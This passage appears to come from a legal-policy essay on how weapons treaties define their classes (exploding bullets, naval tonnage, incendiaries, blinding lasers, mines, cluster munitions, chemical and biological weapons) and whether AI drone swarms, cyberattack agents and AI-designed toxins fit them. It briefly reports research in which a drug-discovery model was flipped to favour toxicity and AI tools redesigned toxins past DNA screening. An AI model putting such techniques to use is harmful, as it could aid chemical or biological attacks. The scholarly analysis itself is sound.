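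The argument from harm would also put ordinary guns in the category. It adds up deaths from a vast number of separate fentanyl sales, mostly to people who meant to take a drug, and guns, counted the same way, kill more than 40,000 Americans a year. The order's warning about a terrorist attack is more persuasive. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol containing fentanyl derivatives into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. But the Chemical Weapons Convention already covers fentanyl held for such an attack, and in 2021 its parties also decided that police may not use aerosols of this kind of drug.

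Critics say that widening the term weakens its connection to the treaties and makes the label negotiable. The second complaint is stronger. A president added fentanyl to the category by signing an order, and a successor could remove it the same way. Prosecutors also have a lot of discretion under section 2332a. In 2013 they charged Eric Harroun, a former American soldier, with conspiring to use a weapon of mass destruction because he had fired a rocket-propelled grenade while fighting against the Syrian government. He pleaded guilty to a lesser arms offence and left prison that year. The same definition would cover thousands of conventional weapons that Iraq had in 2003, when the United States invaded and failed to find the weapons of mass destruction it was looking for.

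It seems fairly clear that widening the term has damaged public understanding, since people who hear of a weapons of mass destruction charge can no longer tell whether the police found a nerve agent or a pipe bomb. Enemark considers giving up the term, partly because its meaning has become so uncertain.

### Whether national definitions have changed the international one

Damage to the treaties is much harder to find. What states do when they apply a treaty can affect its meaning, but only if it shows that the parties agree on the interpretation, and one country's criminal code does not show that. In 1974, the Soviet space station Salyut 3 carried a cannon in orbit with a bore wider than half an inch. If the Outer Space Treaty used the definition in section 2332a, it would have forbidden that cannon as a weapon of mass destruction. Governments do not appear to have concluded that the treaty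 forbade it, even after 1994.

States also kept ordinary explosives separate from weapons of mass destruction when they wrote new international rules. A 1997 convention on terrorist bombings covers any "explosive or other lethal device" without calling it a weapon of mass destruction. Congress implemented the convention in 2002 by creating the offence of bombing a place of public use, and the Boston jury convicted Tsarnaev of that offence among others. American law thus treats his pressure-cooker bombs as weapons of mass destruction in one section and as explosive devices in another, which follows the treaty. In 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, with the United States as a leading sponsor, requiring all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. The resolution covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery, but not grenades.

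There seems to be no clear case of a wider national definition changing the international one. An international treaty has changed a national definition at least once. When Congress implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, it removed chemical weapons from section 2332a and put them under a separate offence that used the convention's definition. Congress restored them to section 2332a in 2004, so prosecutors can now charge a chemical attack under either offence.

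## How treaties defined landmines, lasers, cluster bombs and other weapon classes

Most weapons treaties avoid the term "weapon of mass destruction" and deal with one kind of weapon at a time. Their drafters have defined which weapons are covered in five main ways: by a measurable threshold, by what the weapon is designed to do, by what sets it off, by a list of exclusions, and by a general ban with an exception for permitted purposes. The oldest of these treaties dates from 1868 and the newest from 2008, so there is a long record of how governments handled borderline cases.

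### Measurable thresholds

In the 1860s the Russian army developed a bullet that exploded on hitting something as soft as a human body. The Russian government thought it inhumane and invited other states to St Petersburg to give it up. In the *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*, they agreed not to use "any projectile of a weight below 400 grammes" that was explosive or carried inflammable substances in wars among themselves. *Exploding Bullets (Rule 78)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) explains that the smallest artillery shell of the time weighed 400 grams. The limit therefore separated bullets from the shells that armies meant to keep, and was not directly connected with suffering.

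The separation lasted less than fifty years. In the First World War armies began firing exploding bullets at aircraft, and they later introduced lighter grenades and exploding bullets to use against equipment. According to Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, nobody objected. The common 40 mm infantry grenade weighs about 230 grams, well under the limit. The 1868 parties had reserved the right to reach a new understanding as weapons improved, but never revised the limit.

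The surviving customary rule is narrower and prohibits using bullets that explode inside the human body. Its scope is disputed. According to an article in the legal forum Just Security, the United States objects only to bullets designed to explode in the body, while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also objects to bullets that have this effect without being designed for it. Both appear to accept small grenades that burst in the air above soldiers. Finabel (2026), a body that promotes cooperation between European armies, summarizes the declaration as a ban on explosive bullets, which is probably closer to what the drafters intended than the numerical limit they wrote.

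The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set a threshold that navies then built up to. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy wanted to end a race in battleships, so they capped the tonnage of "capital ships". The treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) defines these as warships, other than aircraft carriers, of more than 10,000 tons or with guns of more than 8 inches (203 mm). Smaller warships had to stay within both limits. The figures suited Britain, which already had cruisers of nearly 10,000 tons with 7.5-inch guns and wanted to keep them.

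The five powers set no limit on how many cruisers each could have, and all began building ships of about 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. By 1931 there were roughly seventy. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) complains that the conference had created "a type no navy could subsequently afford to be without", although European navies had found no need for it in the war. Navies wanted these ships because they were the most powerful the treaty allowed and because their rivals had them.

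Designers also exploited the definitions. A ship counted as an aircraft carrier only above 10,000 tons, so Japan planned the carrier Ryūjō at about 8,000 tons to keep her out of its carrier quota. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed that gap while she was under construction. Her builders had meanwhile added a second hangar to the small hull, and *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022) notes that she needed several modifications to make her seaworthy. The London treaty also capped cruiser tonnage and divided cruisers into two groups at a gun calibre of 6.1 inches. Japan then gave each Mogami-class cruiser fifteen 6.1-inch guns, and replaced them with 8-inch guns after it left the treaty system. Italy simply let its Zara-class cruisers exceed the treaty limit for individual ships, at more than 11,000 tons each.

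Numerical thresholds make a breach a matter of fact. An overweight cruiser broke the treaty whatever Italy thought the treaty was for, and anyone who could measure the ship could prove it. Missile export rules also use numerical thresholds, for range and payload, in large part for this reason.

### Design purpose

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a framework treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. Its Protocol III defines an incendiary weapon as one "primarily designed to set fire to objects or to cause burn injury to persons". Parties may not drop such weapons from aircraft on military targets among concentrations of civilians, and looser rules apply to those fired from the ground. Napalm, which the United States had used in Vietnam to worldwide outrage, clearly meets the definition. The drafters excluded munitions with "incidental" incendiary effects,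 such as flares, tracers and smoke shells, because armies use them routinely.

White phosphorus falls into the gap this left. It ignites on contact with oxygen, burns at around 815°C and gives off thick white smoke. Human Rights Watch's *Uncontrolled Burn* (2026) describes how a shell bursting in the air scatters burning felt wedges over an area 125 to 250 metres across. In 2009 an eight-year-old Afghan girl reached an American military hospital with phosphorus still on her face and in her throat, and it caught fire again when staff gave her oxygen. The harm is about as severe as napalm's, but manufacturers generally design white phosphorus shells to make smoke or light, so, as Ibbotson and Shang (2025) conclude, they do not meet the protocol's definition.

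The gap matters most when an army fires the shells to burn its targets. In Fallujah in 2004, American artillerymen used white phosphorus to drive fighters out of trenches and then hit them with high explosive. Norwegian People's Aid's *Incendiary Weapons*, citing Human Rights Watch, reports that the United States and some other governments consider these munitions outside Protocol III even when soldiers use them deliberately for their incendiary effects. On that reading, a weapon's use is irrelevant to its classification, and the state that owns the weapon holds the best evidence about its design.

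White phosphorus is still subject to the general rules of international humanitarian law, but no specific rule settles in advance whether a particular use is lawful. Human Rights Watch considers Israel's airbursts over populated parts of southern Lebanon between 2023 and 2026 unlawful because they were indiscriminate. It wants states to ban weapons with incendiary effects as well as incendiary weapons. That would close the gap, but the drafters would then have to decide how to treat tracers and ordinary high explosive, which also starts fires. States have not yet been able to take this up because the CCW works by consensus and Russia has blocked a separate agenda item on Protocol III since 2018.

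Protocol IV, which the CCW's parties adopted in October 1995, uses stricter wording. It bans lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. A state therefore cannot defend a blinding weapon by arguing that its main purpose is something else, as the word "primarily" allows for white phosphorus. The protocol counts a loss of sight as seriously disabling if vision with both eyes is worse than 20/200. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and disable optical equipment, even if they incidentally blind someone.

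States agreed to ban blinding laser weapons surprisingly quickly. According to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, the American delegate Michael Matheson argued in January 1995 that a protocol would harm legitimate lasers more than it would help anyone. Nine months later, the United States accepted one. The ICRC's *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* describes the campaign for the ban, which was difficult to justify because lasers do not kill and can be aimed at one person. The ICRC relied on findings from four expert meetings about how blindness affects victims and societies, and on the likelihood that such small weapons would spread widely.

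The timing of the ban on blinding lasers probably helped as much as the argument for it. Iranian soldiers had suffered thousands of eye injuries from Iraqi lasers in the 1980s, and a Chinese company was offering a portable blinding laser for sale, but no major army depended on one yet. The chance to ban AI-enabled weapons before armies depend on them has passed, at least for drones that guide themselves to a target. A blinding laser also needs suitable hardware, whose wavelength and power an inspector can examine, whereas a drone may need only a software update to recognise people.

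### What sets the weapon off

The Mine Ban Convention of 1997 defines anti-personnel mines by how they are triggered. Its definition, which Mine Action Review's *Anti-Personnel Mine* reproduces, covers any mine that will injure, incapacitate or kill someone and is "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". The wording was almost the same in a 1996 CCW protocol, except that it had "primarily designed". The drafters of the ban removed "primarily", so a mine with a second purpose can still count as an anti-personnel mine.

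The same device can fall on either side of this line. The Claymore is an American mine that fires steel balls in one direction. The convention bans it as an anti-personnel mine if a tripwire sets it off, but it is legal if a soldier watches the path and presses a switch. The explosive and the injuries are the same, and the only difference is whether a person decides to fire. The convention has therefore regulated weapons by the absence of a human decision for almost thirty years, without mentioning autonomy. The way a mine senses its victim does not matter. Russia's POM-3 detects footsteps with a seismic sensor, and it is as much an anti-personnel mine as one with a pressure plate.

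Anti-vehicle mines were harder to classify. Some have anti-handling devices, which explode the mine if someone tries to move it. Under the convention, such a device does not by itself make an anti-vehicle mine an anti-personnel mine. Human Rights Watch's *Antivehicle Mines with Sensitive Fuzes or Antihandling Devices* (2002) reports that campaigners called this provision "the major weakness in the treaty". The negotiators narrowed the exception by defining an anti-handling device as one that reacts to tampering or intentional disturbance, so a device that goes off when a passer-by stumbles against the mine is harder to fit into it.

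Other anti-vehicle mines have fuzes that a person on foot can set off, such as a tripwire, or a tilt rod that detonates the mine when pushed over. States disagreed about whether these mines are "designed" to be exploded by a person. Landmine Monitor (2006) listed Denmark, France, Japan and Britain as holding that the convention does not apply to anti-vehicle mines, whatever their fuzes, and about two dozen states as disagreeing. Australia, one of the two dozen, classified mines by function, so it considered an anti-vehicle mine that could detonate on contact with a person to be an anti-personnel mine (ICRC, 2005). The ICRC (2006) quotes Germany as including mines that a person might set off by accident. A United Nations (2001) paper notes that some governments had already destroyed certain anti-vehicle mines because they thought them as dangerous to civilians as anti-personnel mines.

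Both readings fit the text. Britain and France looked at the designer's intended target, while Australia looked at what the fuze would do, which amounts to a capability test. The Australian reading is easier to check because an engineer can measure how much pressure sets off a fuze, but not what its designer intended.

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision on weapon reviews, classes landmines and "more sophisticated automated systems" together as victim-activated weapons. It argues that such weapons spare civilians only if the mechanism does not respond to them or they never come near it. Some governments want to ban autonomous weapons that target people for similar reasons. Makers of AI weapons could answer that image recognition, unlike a mine's trigger, can avoid responding to civilians. That may well be true when the target is a tank, but it is much less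 convincing when the targets are people, because a camera would have to distinguish a soldier from a hunter, and a soldier who is fighting from one who is trying to surrender.

### Listed exclusions and sensor-fuzed munitions

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions defines a broad class of weapons, then excludes some of them. It describes a cluster munition as a conventional munition "designed to disperse or release explosive submunitions each weighing less than 20 kilograms". Submunitions are small bombs, and the United Nations' *Convention on Cluster Munitions* notes that a single attack may deliver many thousands of them. They harm civilians by covering a wide area and leaving duds that can explode years later.

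The convention leaves out munitions that dispense flares, smoke or radar decoys, those with electrical or electronic effects, and those designed exclusively for air defence. It also exempts any munition that meets five conditions:

1. It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
2. Each submunition weighs more than 4 kg.
3. Each is "designed to detect and engage a single target object".
4. Each has an electronic mechanism that makes it destroy itself.
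5. Each also has an electronic feature that deactivates it, for example when its battery runs out.

These conditions fit particular products. Germany's SMArt 155 and the Franco-Swedish BONUS are artillery shells that each release two submunitions over a group of vehicles. The submunitions spin as they fall and scan the ground with sensors. If one detects what looks like a vehicle, it fires a metal slug through the roof; otherwise it destroys itself. Germany, France and Sweden could therefore join the convention and keep their shells. The United States has not joined. Its CBU-97 bomb works in a similar way but releases 40 small warheads from ten larger submunitions, so it fails the first condition.

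Sensor-based targeting thus became a ground for exemption. Ordinary submunitions were considered indiscriminate because they explode wherever they land. If each one detects and targets a single vehicle and otherwise destroys itself, fewer should hit anything else or be left unexploded on the ground. The text requires the five characteristics "in order to avoid indiscriminate area effects" and the risks from duds.

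The third condition requires a submunition to detect and engage one object, but not to pick the right one. The convention sets no maximum error rate, and its operative text does not require a sensor to tell a tank from a bus. Sensors and backup mechanisms also fail. When Saudi-led forces dropped a version of the CBU-97 in Yemen in 2015, some of its warheads landed without exploding.

The Mine Ban Convention bans a weapon for firing without a human decision, yet a similar mechanism helps a weapon qualify for the cluster convention's exemption. The contradiction is smaller in practice, because a gunner chooses where and when to fire a SMArt shell and its submunitions search for seconds, whereas a mine can wait for decades. But the exemption's five conditions do not limit when or where the submunitions search. A government that wants lenient treatment for accurate AI weapons can cite the exemption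 as a precedent. Its opponents can reply that the drafters did not trust sensors alone, and also required small numbers of submunitions and two safeguards against duds.

### The general purpose criterion

The Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions use a general purpose criterion, a rule that covers every item of a kind unless the holder has it for a permitted purpose. Their drafters could not list every germ and poison, and they could not ban them all because medicine and industry need many of them.

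The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons in stages. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its action on life processes. Toxic chemicals and their precursors are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and their types and quantities must be consistent with those purposes. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. They also include military uses that do not depend on toxicity, so the convention normally does not cover white phosphorus, which armies use to burn or to make smoke.

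The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar rule for germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The rule applies whatever their origin or method of production, so it covers a pathogen designed with an AI model in the same way as a natural one.

The criterion has worked for unlisted substances. The chemical convention's lists determine what states must declare and what inspectors visit, not what counts as a weapon. In 2018 attackers whom Britain identified as Russian intelligence officers used a Novichok, a nerve agent that was not then on the lists, in the English city of Salisbury. It was still a chemical weapon, and the parties added Novichoks to the lists the following year. Chlorine remains unlisted, but the chlorine cylinders that Syrian government helicopters dropped on towns were also chemical weapons.

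States have tested the limits of the criterion mainly through its exception for law enforcement. Police may use tear gas against rioters, but soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare. In 2024 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons found a tear gas called CS in samples from the Ukrainian front line. The same grenade can be lawful police equipment or a chemical weapon, so an official cannot classify it without knowing how its holder intends to use it.

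The purpose of a biological agent is difficult to prove, but the quantity can be evidence. A laboratory developing a vaccine does not need tonnes of anthrax spores. The Soviet Union secretly produced tonnes of them after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, which clearly prohibited this but had no inspectors to detect it.

An equivalent rule for AI would be easy to write but hard to apply. The chemical convention uses toxicity as a scientific boundary, but nothing comparable separates dangerous software from the rest. Quantity would also be no use as evidence, because one copy of a general-purpose model can be used for both hospital work and a cyberattack, and its holder can make a thousand more at almost no cost.

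### The seven systems under these treaties

None of these treaties names the seven example systems, but small changes in design or use can bring the armed drones within them.

The quadcopter normally falls outside all of these definitions. But if it lands beside a path and waits until its software detonates it when a person comes near, it closely resembles an anti-personnel mine. Its owner could object that the convention covers only munitions "designed to be placed" on or near the ground, and that a quadcopter is designed to fly. If a pilot watching the video triggers the explosion instead, the quadcopter has the same legal status as a Claymore that a person detonates with a switch.

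The classification of the swarm depends on how the drones are launched. If a missile releases the thousand drones in flight and each weighs less than 20 kg, the missile looks like a cluster munition, with too many submunitions to qualify for the exemption. If the drones take off from the ground one by one, the convention probably does not apply. Drones released from a dispenser attached to an aircraft may also fall outside the convention, because its separate rule on such dispensers covers only bomblets that are "not self-propelled". The danger to the people below could be the same in each case. The drones might also weigh less than 400 grams each, but states have ignored that limit for so long that it would hardly matter.

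The Harpy detects and engages a single target, like an exempted submunition, but it needs no exemption because it is not released from a larger munition. It is not an anti-personnel mine, since it homes in on a radar rather than being set off by a person. The Phalanx fires solid metal rounds, so the 400-gram rule does not apply to it. None of these definitions covers the decision-support system, the cyberattack agent or the general-purpose model, because they contain no explosive, laser, germ or toxic chemical.

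### The five methods compared

This table compares the methods against the five standards for a definition. The general purpose criterion does well on all of them except checking, and measurable thresholds show nearly the opposite pattern.

| Method | Catches the weapons behind the rule | Leaves out the rest | Usable before an attack | Others can check it | Survives technical change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
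| Measurable threshold (400 grams; 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns) | At first | Only while the number fits what armies want to keep | Yes | Yes, with access to the weapon | No |
| Design purpose (incendiaries, blinding lasers) | Lasers yes, white phosphorus no | Yes | Yes, if the maker's account is honest | Poorly, unless the hardware reveals the purpose | Fairly well |
| What sets it off (anti-personnel mines) | Yes, except for some disputed anti-vehicle mines | Yes | Yes | Mostly, by testing the fuze | Yes for new sensors, less so if software can change the trigger |
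| Listed exclusions (cluster munitions) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Numbers and weights yes, sensor performance less so | Partly, because the exemption fits the products of 2008 |
| General purpose criterion (chemical and biological weapons) | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a judgement about purpose | Only with inspections, and then imperfectly | Yes |

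## Defining AI weapons by their effects

Treaties on particular weapons cover an armed drone swarm only if its drones resemble a mine or a cluster munition. Some scholars therefore turn back to the category of weapons of mass destruction, whose 1948 definition includes future weapons with comparable destructive effects. International humanitarian law (IHL) also has a narrower test based on effects, for weapons whose harm nobody can direct or contain.

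### The argument that swarms are weapons of mass destruction

The argument begins with the number of people needed to use a weapon. In *Robots in war*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2016) points out that a million Kalashnikov rifles can kill a great many people only if a million soldiers carry them, and those soldiers need the support of more or less a whole state. A million autonomous weapons would need only a few people to buy and program them. In 2017 Russell helped make *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which tiny quadcopters use face recognition to hunt down students and politicians.

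Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, developed this into a claim about legal categories. He limits it to armed drones that move and choose targets by themselves and that communicate, so that each one adjusts to what the others do. Many drones without that link are only "drones en masse". The argument has three premises:

1. A large enough swarm can kill as many people as any threshold for mass destruction requires.
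2. The swarm cannot reliably spare civilians, because nobody can supervise thousands of drones at once and software cannot judge who is a lawful target.
3. These two properties are what separate the listed weapons from conventional ones, so the swarm is comparable to them.

Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, reaches the same conclusion for large swarms. She accepts that the label would not immediately restrict most uses, but hopes its stigma would deter states. Kallenborn cites a 2012 American poll in which support for military involvement in Syria rose from 17 to 63 percent if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its people. The poll is weak evidence for the label's stigma because the question was specifically about chemical weapons, so it does not show that people would react the same way to drones reclassified under the law.

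### How many drones mass destruction would take

If each drone can kill at most one person, the death toll is the number of drones multiplied by the share that arrive and the share of arrivals that kill. Suppose, for illustration, that half arrive and half of those kill. A swarm of 1,000 drones would then kill 250 people, and killing 100,000 people would take 400,000 drones.

The share of drones that arrive could be much lower or higher. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Russia attacked Ukraine with 1,567 drones on 13 and 14 May 2026, according to the German broadcaster DW. He said that Ukraine intercepted 94 percent of them (CBS News 2026), leaving 6 percent. Most of the drones in the attack were large, long-range models that defenders could track for hours. Small drones at the front succeed more often, and the CSIS study of Ukraine put the success rate of those with autonomous navigation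 at around 70 to 80 percent.

The table applies these rates to three attacks with listed weapons, still assuming that half of the arriving drones kill. Kallenborn puts the deaths at Hiroshima at about 20,000 soldiers and 70,000 to 126,000 civilians. Estimates of the deaths at Halabja, the Kurdish town that Iraqi aircraft attacked with chemical weapons in 1988, commonly range from 3,200 to 5,000. The sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 14 people, one of whom died of her injuries 25 years later.

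| Attack | Deaths | Drones needed if 6% arrive | If 50% arrive | If 75% arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo subway, sarin | 14 | about 470 | 56 | 38 |
| Halabja, chemical weapons | 3,200 to 5,000 | 107,000 to 167,000 | 12,800 to 20,000 | 8,500 to 13,300 |
| Hiroshima, atomic bomb | 90,000 to 146,000 | 3 to 4.9 million | 360,000 to 584,000 | 240,000 to 389,000 |

A swarm of 1,000 drones would kill more people than the Tokyo attack at every arrival rate in the table, but fewer than the Halabja attack even if every drone killed one person. So for a swarm of this size, the choice of benchmark matters more than the quality of the defences, and the 1948 text allows either the atomic bomb or the "other weapons" as the benchmark.

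The Tokyo subway attack is an easy benchmark to meet, because the attackers used impure sarin and released it by piercing plastic bags with umbrellas. But the swarm could still match the Office of Technology Assessment's estimate of 60 to 200 deaths from a sarin missile. Kallenborn thinks the definition is useless because its benchmark is so low. Assassins have used the toxin ricin to kill one person at a time, so any weapon at least as deadly as a handgun would be "comparable". He relies instead on three reasons for treating weapons of mass destruction separately: the degree of harm, the moral objection to indiscriminate killing, and an unusual way of causing injury, such as disease or radiation. He accepts that swarms don't meet the third, because they kill with bullets and explosives.

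A state could afford to build 400,000 drones. At an illustrative $500 each, they would cost $200 million, roughly the price of two modern fighter jets, and Ukraine already makes millions of small drones a year. Moving and launching them is harder. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Russell imagines a million quadcopters in one shipping container, each with three grams of explosive. A standard 40-foot container holds about 67 cubic metres, so each quadcopter would have to fit into a cube about 4 cm across. The World Economic Forum's *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* (2022) notes that full autonomy then required quadcopters about 50 cm wide. If each of those packs into a box 15 cm high, a container holds about 1,800, and 400,000 drones fill more than 220 containers. Someone then has to charge and launch them within a few kilometres of the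 victims. A swarm of 1,000 would fit into a single container.

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon working group behind American policy on autonomous weapons, called *Slaughterbots* science fiction. Mind Matters (2018) quotes him disputing the film's assumptions that governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defences exist, and that terrorists could obtain the drones and coordinate a large attack. His objection about mass production looks weaker now, although armies use their small drones more like artillery shells than like atomic bombs. His point about defences has held up better in some places than in others. Kallenborn mentions 537 counter-drone systems on the market, as well as plain nets, but expects crowds of civilians to have almost no protection. The computer security researcher Nicholas Weaver adds that police cannot carry secret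 military systems around a city in their cars.

The largest real attacks have killed far fewer people than the illustrative figures would suggest. Ukrainian authorities at first counted at least 22 civilian deaths from the May 2026 attack, which combined 1,567 drones with missiles. WNYC's *Death toll in attack on Kyiv apartment building now stands at 24* (2026) later reported 24 deaths in one building hit by a cruise missile, so the drones seem to have killed few people. The Kyiv Post's *Russia Hits Ukraine With Record 1,400+ Drones Amid Renewed Peace Push* reports that 805 Russian drones killed at least four civilians on an earlier night. In November 2026, Russia said it had shot down 1,336 drones in one night, in what The Jerusalem Post's *Ukraine unleashes record drone barrage on Russia, damages Crimea bridge* describes as Ukraine's biggest overnight attack. Officials in two Russian regions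 reported nine people injured, according to ABC News' *Ukraine fires 1,336 drones into Russia in one of war's largest attacks* (2026).

These figures are a good guide to how many drones an army can launch, but not to what a swarm hunting people would do. Many of the drones were aimed at refineries, railways and power supplies, and most flew planned routes without coordinating, so they were drones en masse rather than a swarm.

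There seems to be no public record of an army sending a thousand armed drones into combat as one coordinated swarm. Swarms used in combat have been much smaller. Viveros Álvarez recounts that Israel used one in 2021 to find Hamas fighters for ground-based missiles to strike. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian forces had used the company Swarmer's software in more than a hundred operations, usually with three drones at a time. The American and Chinese displays of 2026 were not combat operations.

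### Whether scale belongs to the weapon or the attack

Almost any weapon will cause mass death if used in large enough numbers. In Rwanda in 1994, killers armed largely with machetes and clubs murdered at least half a million people. Kallenborn is right that 10,000 drones with large bombs and missiles would pass virtually any threshold, but so would 10,000 bombers, and the drafters of the 1948 definition of weapons of mass destruction deliberately left bombers out.

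Russell replies that autonomous weapons, unlike machetes, can kill without a person wielding them. This is a strong reason to worry about them, because a small group could do what used to take an army. It is a weaker reason to apply the 1948 clause to them, because the clause compares weapons by their destructive effect, not by how many people are needed to produce it. Landmines also kill without a soldier operating each one, and states dealt with them in a separate treaty.

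Kallenborn's distinction between swarms and drones en masse suggests another answer, that many drones count as one weapon if they communicate with one another. This would settle the counting problem, but it would exclude a thousand drones flying to preset addresses, which might kill as many people as a thousand that communicate. An owner could also avoid the category by switching off a radio link.

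The best argument against judging drones one at a time is that chemical weapons also have to be used in large numbers to cause mass casualties. The attack on Halabja took many bombs from many aircraft, and Kallenborn's figure of about 90,000 gas deaths in the First World War covers years of shelling. However, chemical weapons are listed by kind, so a chemical shell counts as a weapon of mass destruction even if it kills nobody. A conventionally armed drone can qualify only through its effects, so its classification depends on how many people it kills.

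Kallenborn proposes a "swarm score" that would combine the number of armed drones with the size and type of their munitions. Its advantage is that officials could calculate it before an attack instead of waiting for casualties. But it is hard to decide which drones to count. Ten thousand quadcopters in a warehouse are not a swarm until someone installs the swarming software, and a state could spread them over a hundred warehouses.

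Russell describes a simpler compromise from a 2019 meeting of supporters and opponents of a ban. States would ban autonomous weapons below a minimum weight and explosive payload, to rule out the small anti-personnel weapons that make huge swarms possible. Each drone would then be legal or illegal on its own, and an inspector could weigh it. The threshold would be measurable, like the 400-gram limit of 1868, but would presumably need more revision than that limit received. Russell considers the compromise better than nothing, but dislikes allowing larger machines to decide whom to kill.

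### The premise about civilians

The two main proponents of the argument disagree about its second premise. Kallenborn thinks autonomous swarms are indiscriminate for now, because software may mistake a rake for a rifle, and even a man with a rifle may be a farmer or a soldier too badly wounded to fight. Viveros Álvarez fears that one drone could mistake a school bus for a target and pass the error on to the rest of the swarm.

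Russell considers the emphasis on accidental targeting a mistake. He worries that swarms would be selective, and could kill every male aged 12 to 60 in a city or every member of an ethnic group. Kallenborn also warns of genocide by drones that detect ethnic features, which seems to conflict with his second premise. But a swarm could be both selective and prone to accidental targeting, because recognising someone's appearance is easier than judging whether he is surrendering. Still, a massacre of people chosen by the weapon's owner is a deliberate attack on civilians, which is illegal however accurate the weapon is.

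The premise could also stop being true. Kallenborn concedes that better technology may enable swarms to discriminate, though one of the forecasts he cites, from 2012, expected only limited progress within 50 years. Drones in Ukraine already recognise some kinds of target, but telling a tank from a truck is much easier than judging a person's legal status. If the premise were part of the definition, a software update could take a swarm out of the category. A nuclear weapon, by contrast, is still a weapon of mass destruction even when it kills no civilians, as might happen if a nuclear depth charge destroyed a submarine in mid-ocean.

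The 1948 text does not mention civilians, so anyone who relies on it can drop the second premise and argue from destructive effect alone. The argument then depends on which benchmark they choose.

### Cyberattacks

The 1948 clause does not seem to require an explosion, since nerve gas is one of the weapons it uses for comparison, and it does not obviously require poison or radiation either. A cyberattack that killed enough people might therefore qualify, and it would certainly fit the "mass effect" definitions that some American agencies have used.

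Real cyberattacks have come nowhere near this. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for a few hours, with no known deaths. A longer outage in bad weather could be much worse. When a winter storm blacked out much of Texas in February 2021, the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most of them from cold. An attack that caused a comparable blackout would kill many times more people than the Tokyo sarin attack did, but far fewer than the bombing of Hiroshima.

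Russell's point about labour applies even more strongly to a cyberattack agent than to drones, because its owner can copy it at almost no cost. A thousand copies could probe a thousand power companies at once. However, the copies may all exploit the same few flaws, so defenders who repair those flaws can stop many copies together.

The agent is still hard to classify, mainly because its effect depends on what it attacks. Testing it on a copy of one network would show little about what it could do to another. Kallenborn rejects a purely effects-based definition for a related reason. Such a definition would count chemical plants as weapons of mass destruction, because terrorists could attack them and release the gas.

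States can regulate the worst cases more easily by protecting specific targets. Article 56 of Additional Protocol I restricts attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations that may release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses. It applies whether the attacker uses a bomb or a computer program, so nobody has to decide whether the program is a weapon of mass destruction. Article 56 does not cover ordinary power grids, so only the general rules on attacks protect them.

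### Pathogens and toxins designed with AI

A new disease or poison could cause enormous harm, but the general purpose criterion in the biological and chemical weapons conventions already covers it, whatever tool its makers used to design it.

In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Urbina and colleagues showed how easily software can suggest toxic molecules. They took a program that normally penalised toxicity in candidate medicines and made it reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours, it generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold for predicted toxicity, including the nerve agent VX and many unknown compounds. The researchers did not make any of them. If a hostile state made one, it would have a chemical weapon, whether or not the Chemical Weapons Convention lists the compound.

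A file of designs is not a chemical or a germ, so the chemical and biological weapons conventions do not treat it as a weapon. They do forbid states to "develop" these weapons, and a state that designed a pathogen for an attack would probably breach that ban before it had grown anything. The breach would be difficult to prove, because a vaccine laboratory might have very similar files. The conventions also differ in how they treat weapons used against plants. An AI-designed microbe that destroyed crops would fall under the biological convention, while a new herbicide would be a chemical weapon only if it were also toxic to people or animals.

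Lists are more vulnerable to AI than the treaties are. Companies that make DNA to order check requests against lists of known dangerous sequences. Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that AI tools could redesign toxins so that some screening programs missed them, and that updated programs caught most of the redesigned versions. This weakness is a problem for the people who run the screening, but it does not create a gap in the definition of a biological weapon.

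### Effects that "cannot be anticipated and limited"

International humanitarian law has an effects test that a weapon can fail without being as destructive as the Hiroshima bomb. Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks with weapons that the attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. A contagious pathogen is the clearest example of the second kind, because the attacker cannot control how far it spreads.

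The Yugoslavia tribunal applied the first kind of test in the case of Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader whose forces fired Orkan rockets at Zagreb in 1995. At the range they chose, a rocket could land about a kilometre off in any direction, and each one scattered 288 bomblets. The tribunal found that the weapon could not hit specific targets. The judges relied on this measurable error but also on the range and the dense population, so even this finding was partly about how Martić's forces used the rocket.

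The Geneva negotiators included two versions of the test in their draft rules for lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) prohibits any use of systems that are "inherently indiscriminate". It separately prohibits using systems if, "in the circumstances of their use", their effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls the second prohibition essential and links it to requirements that a system be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

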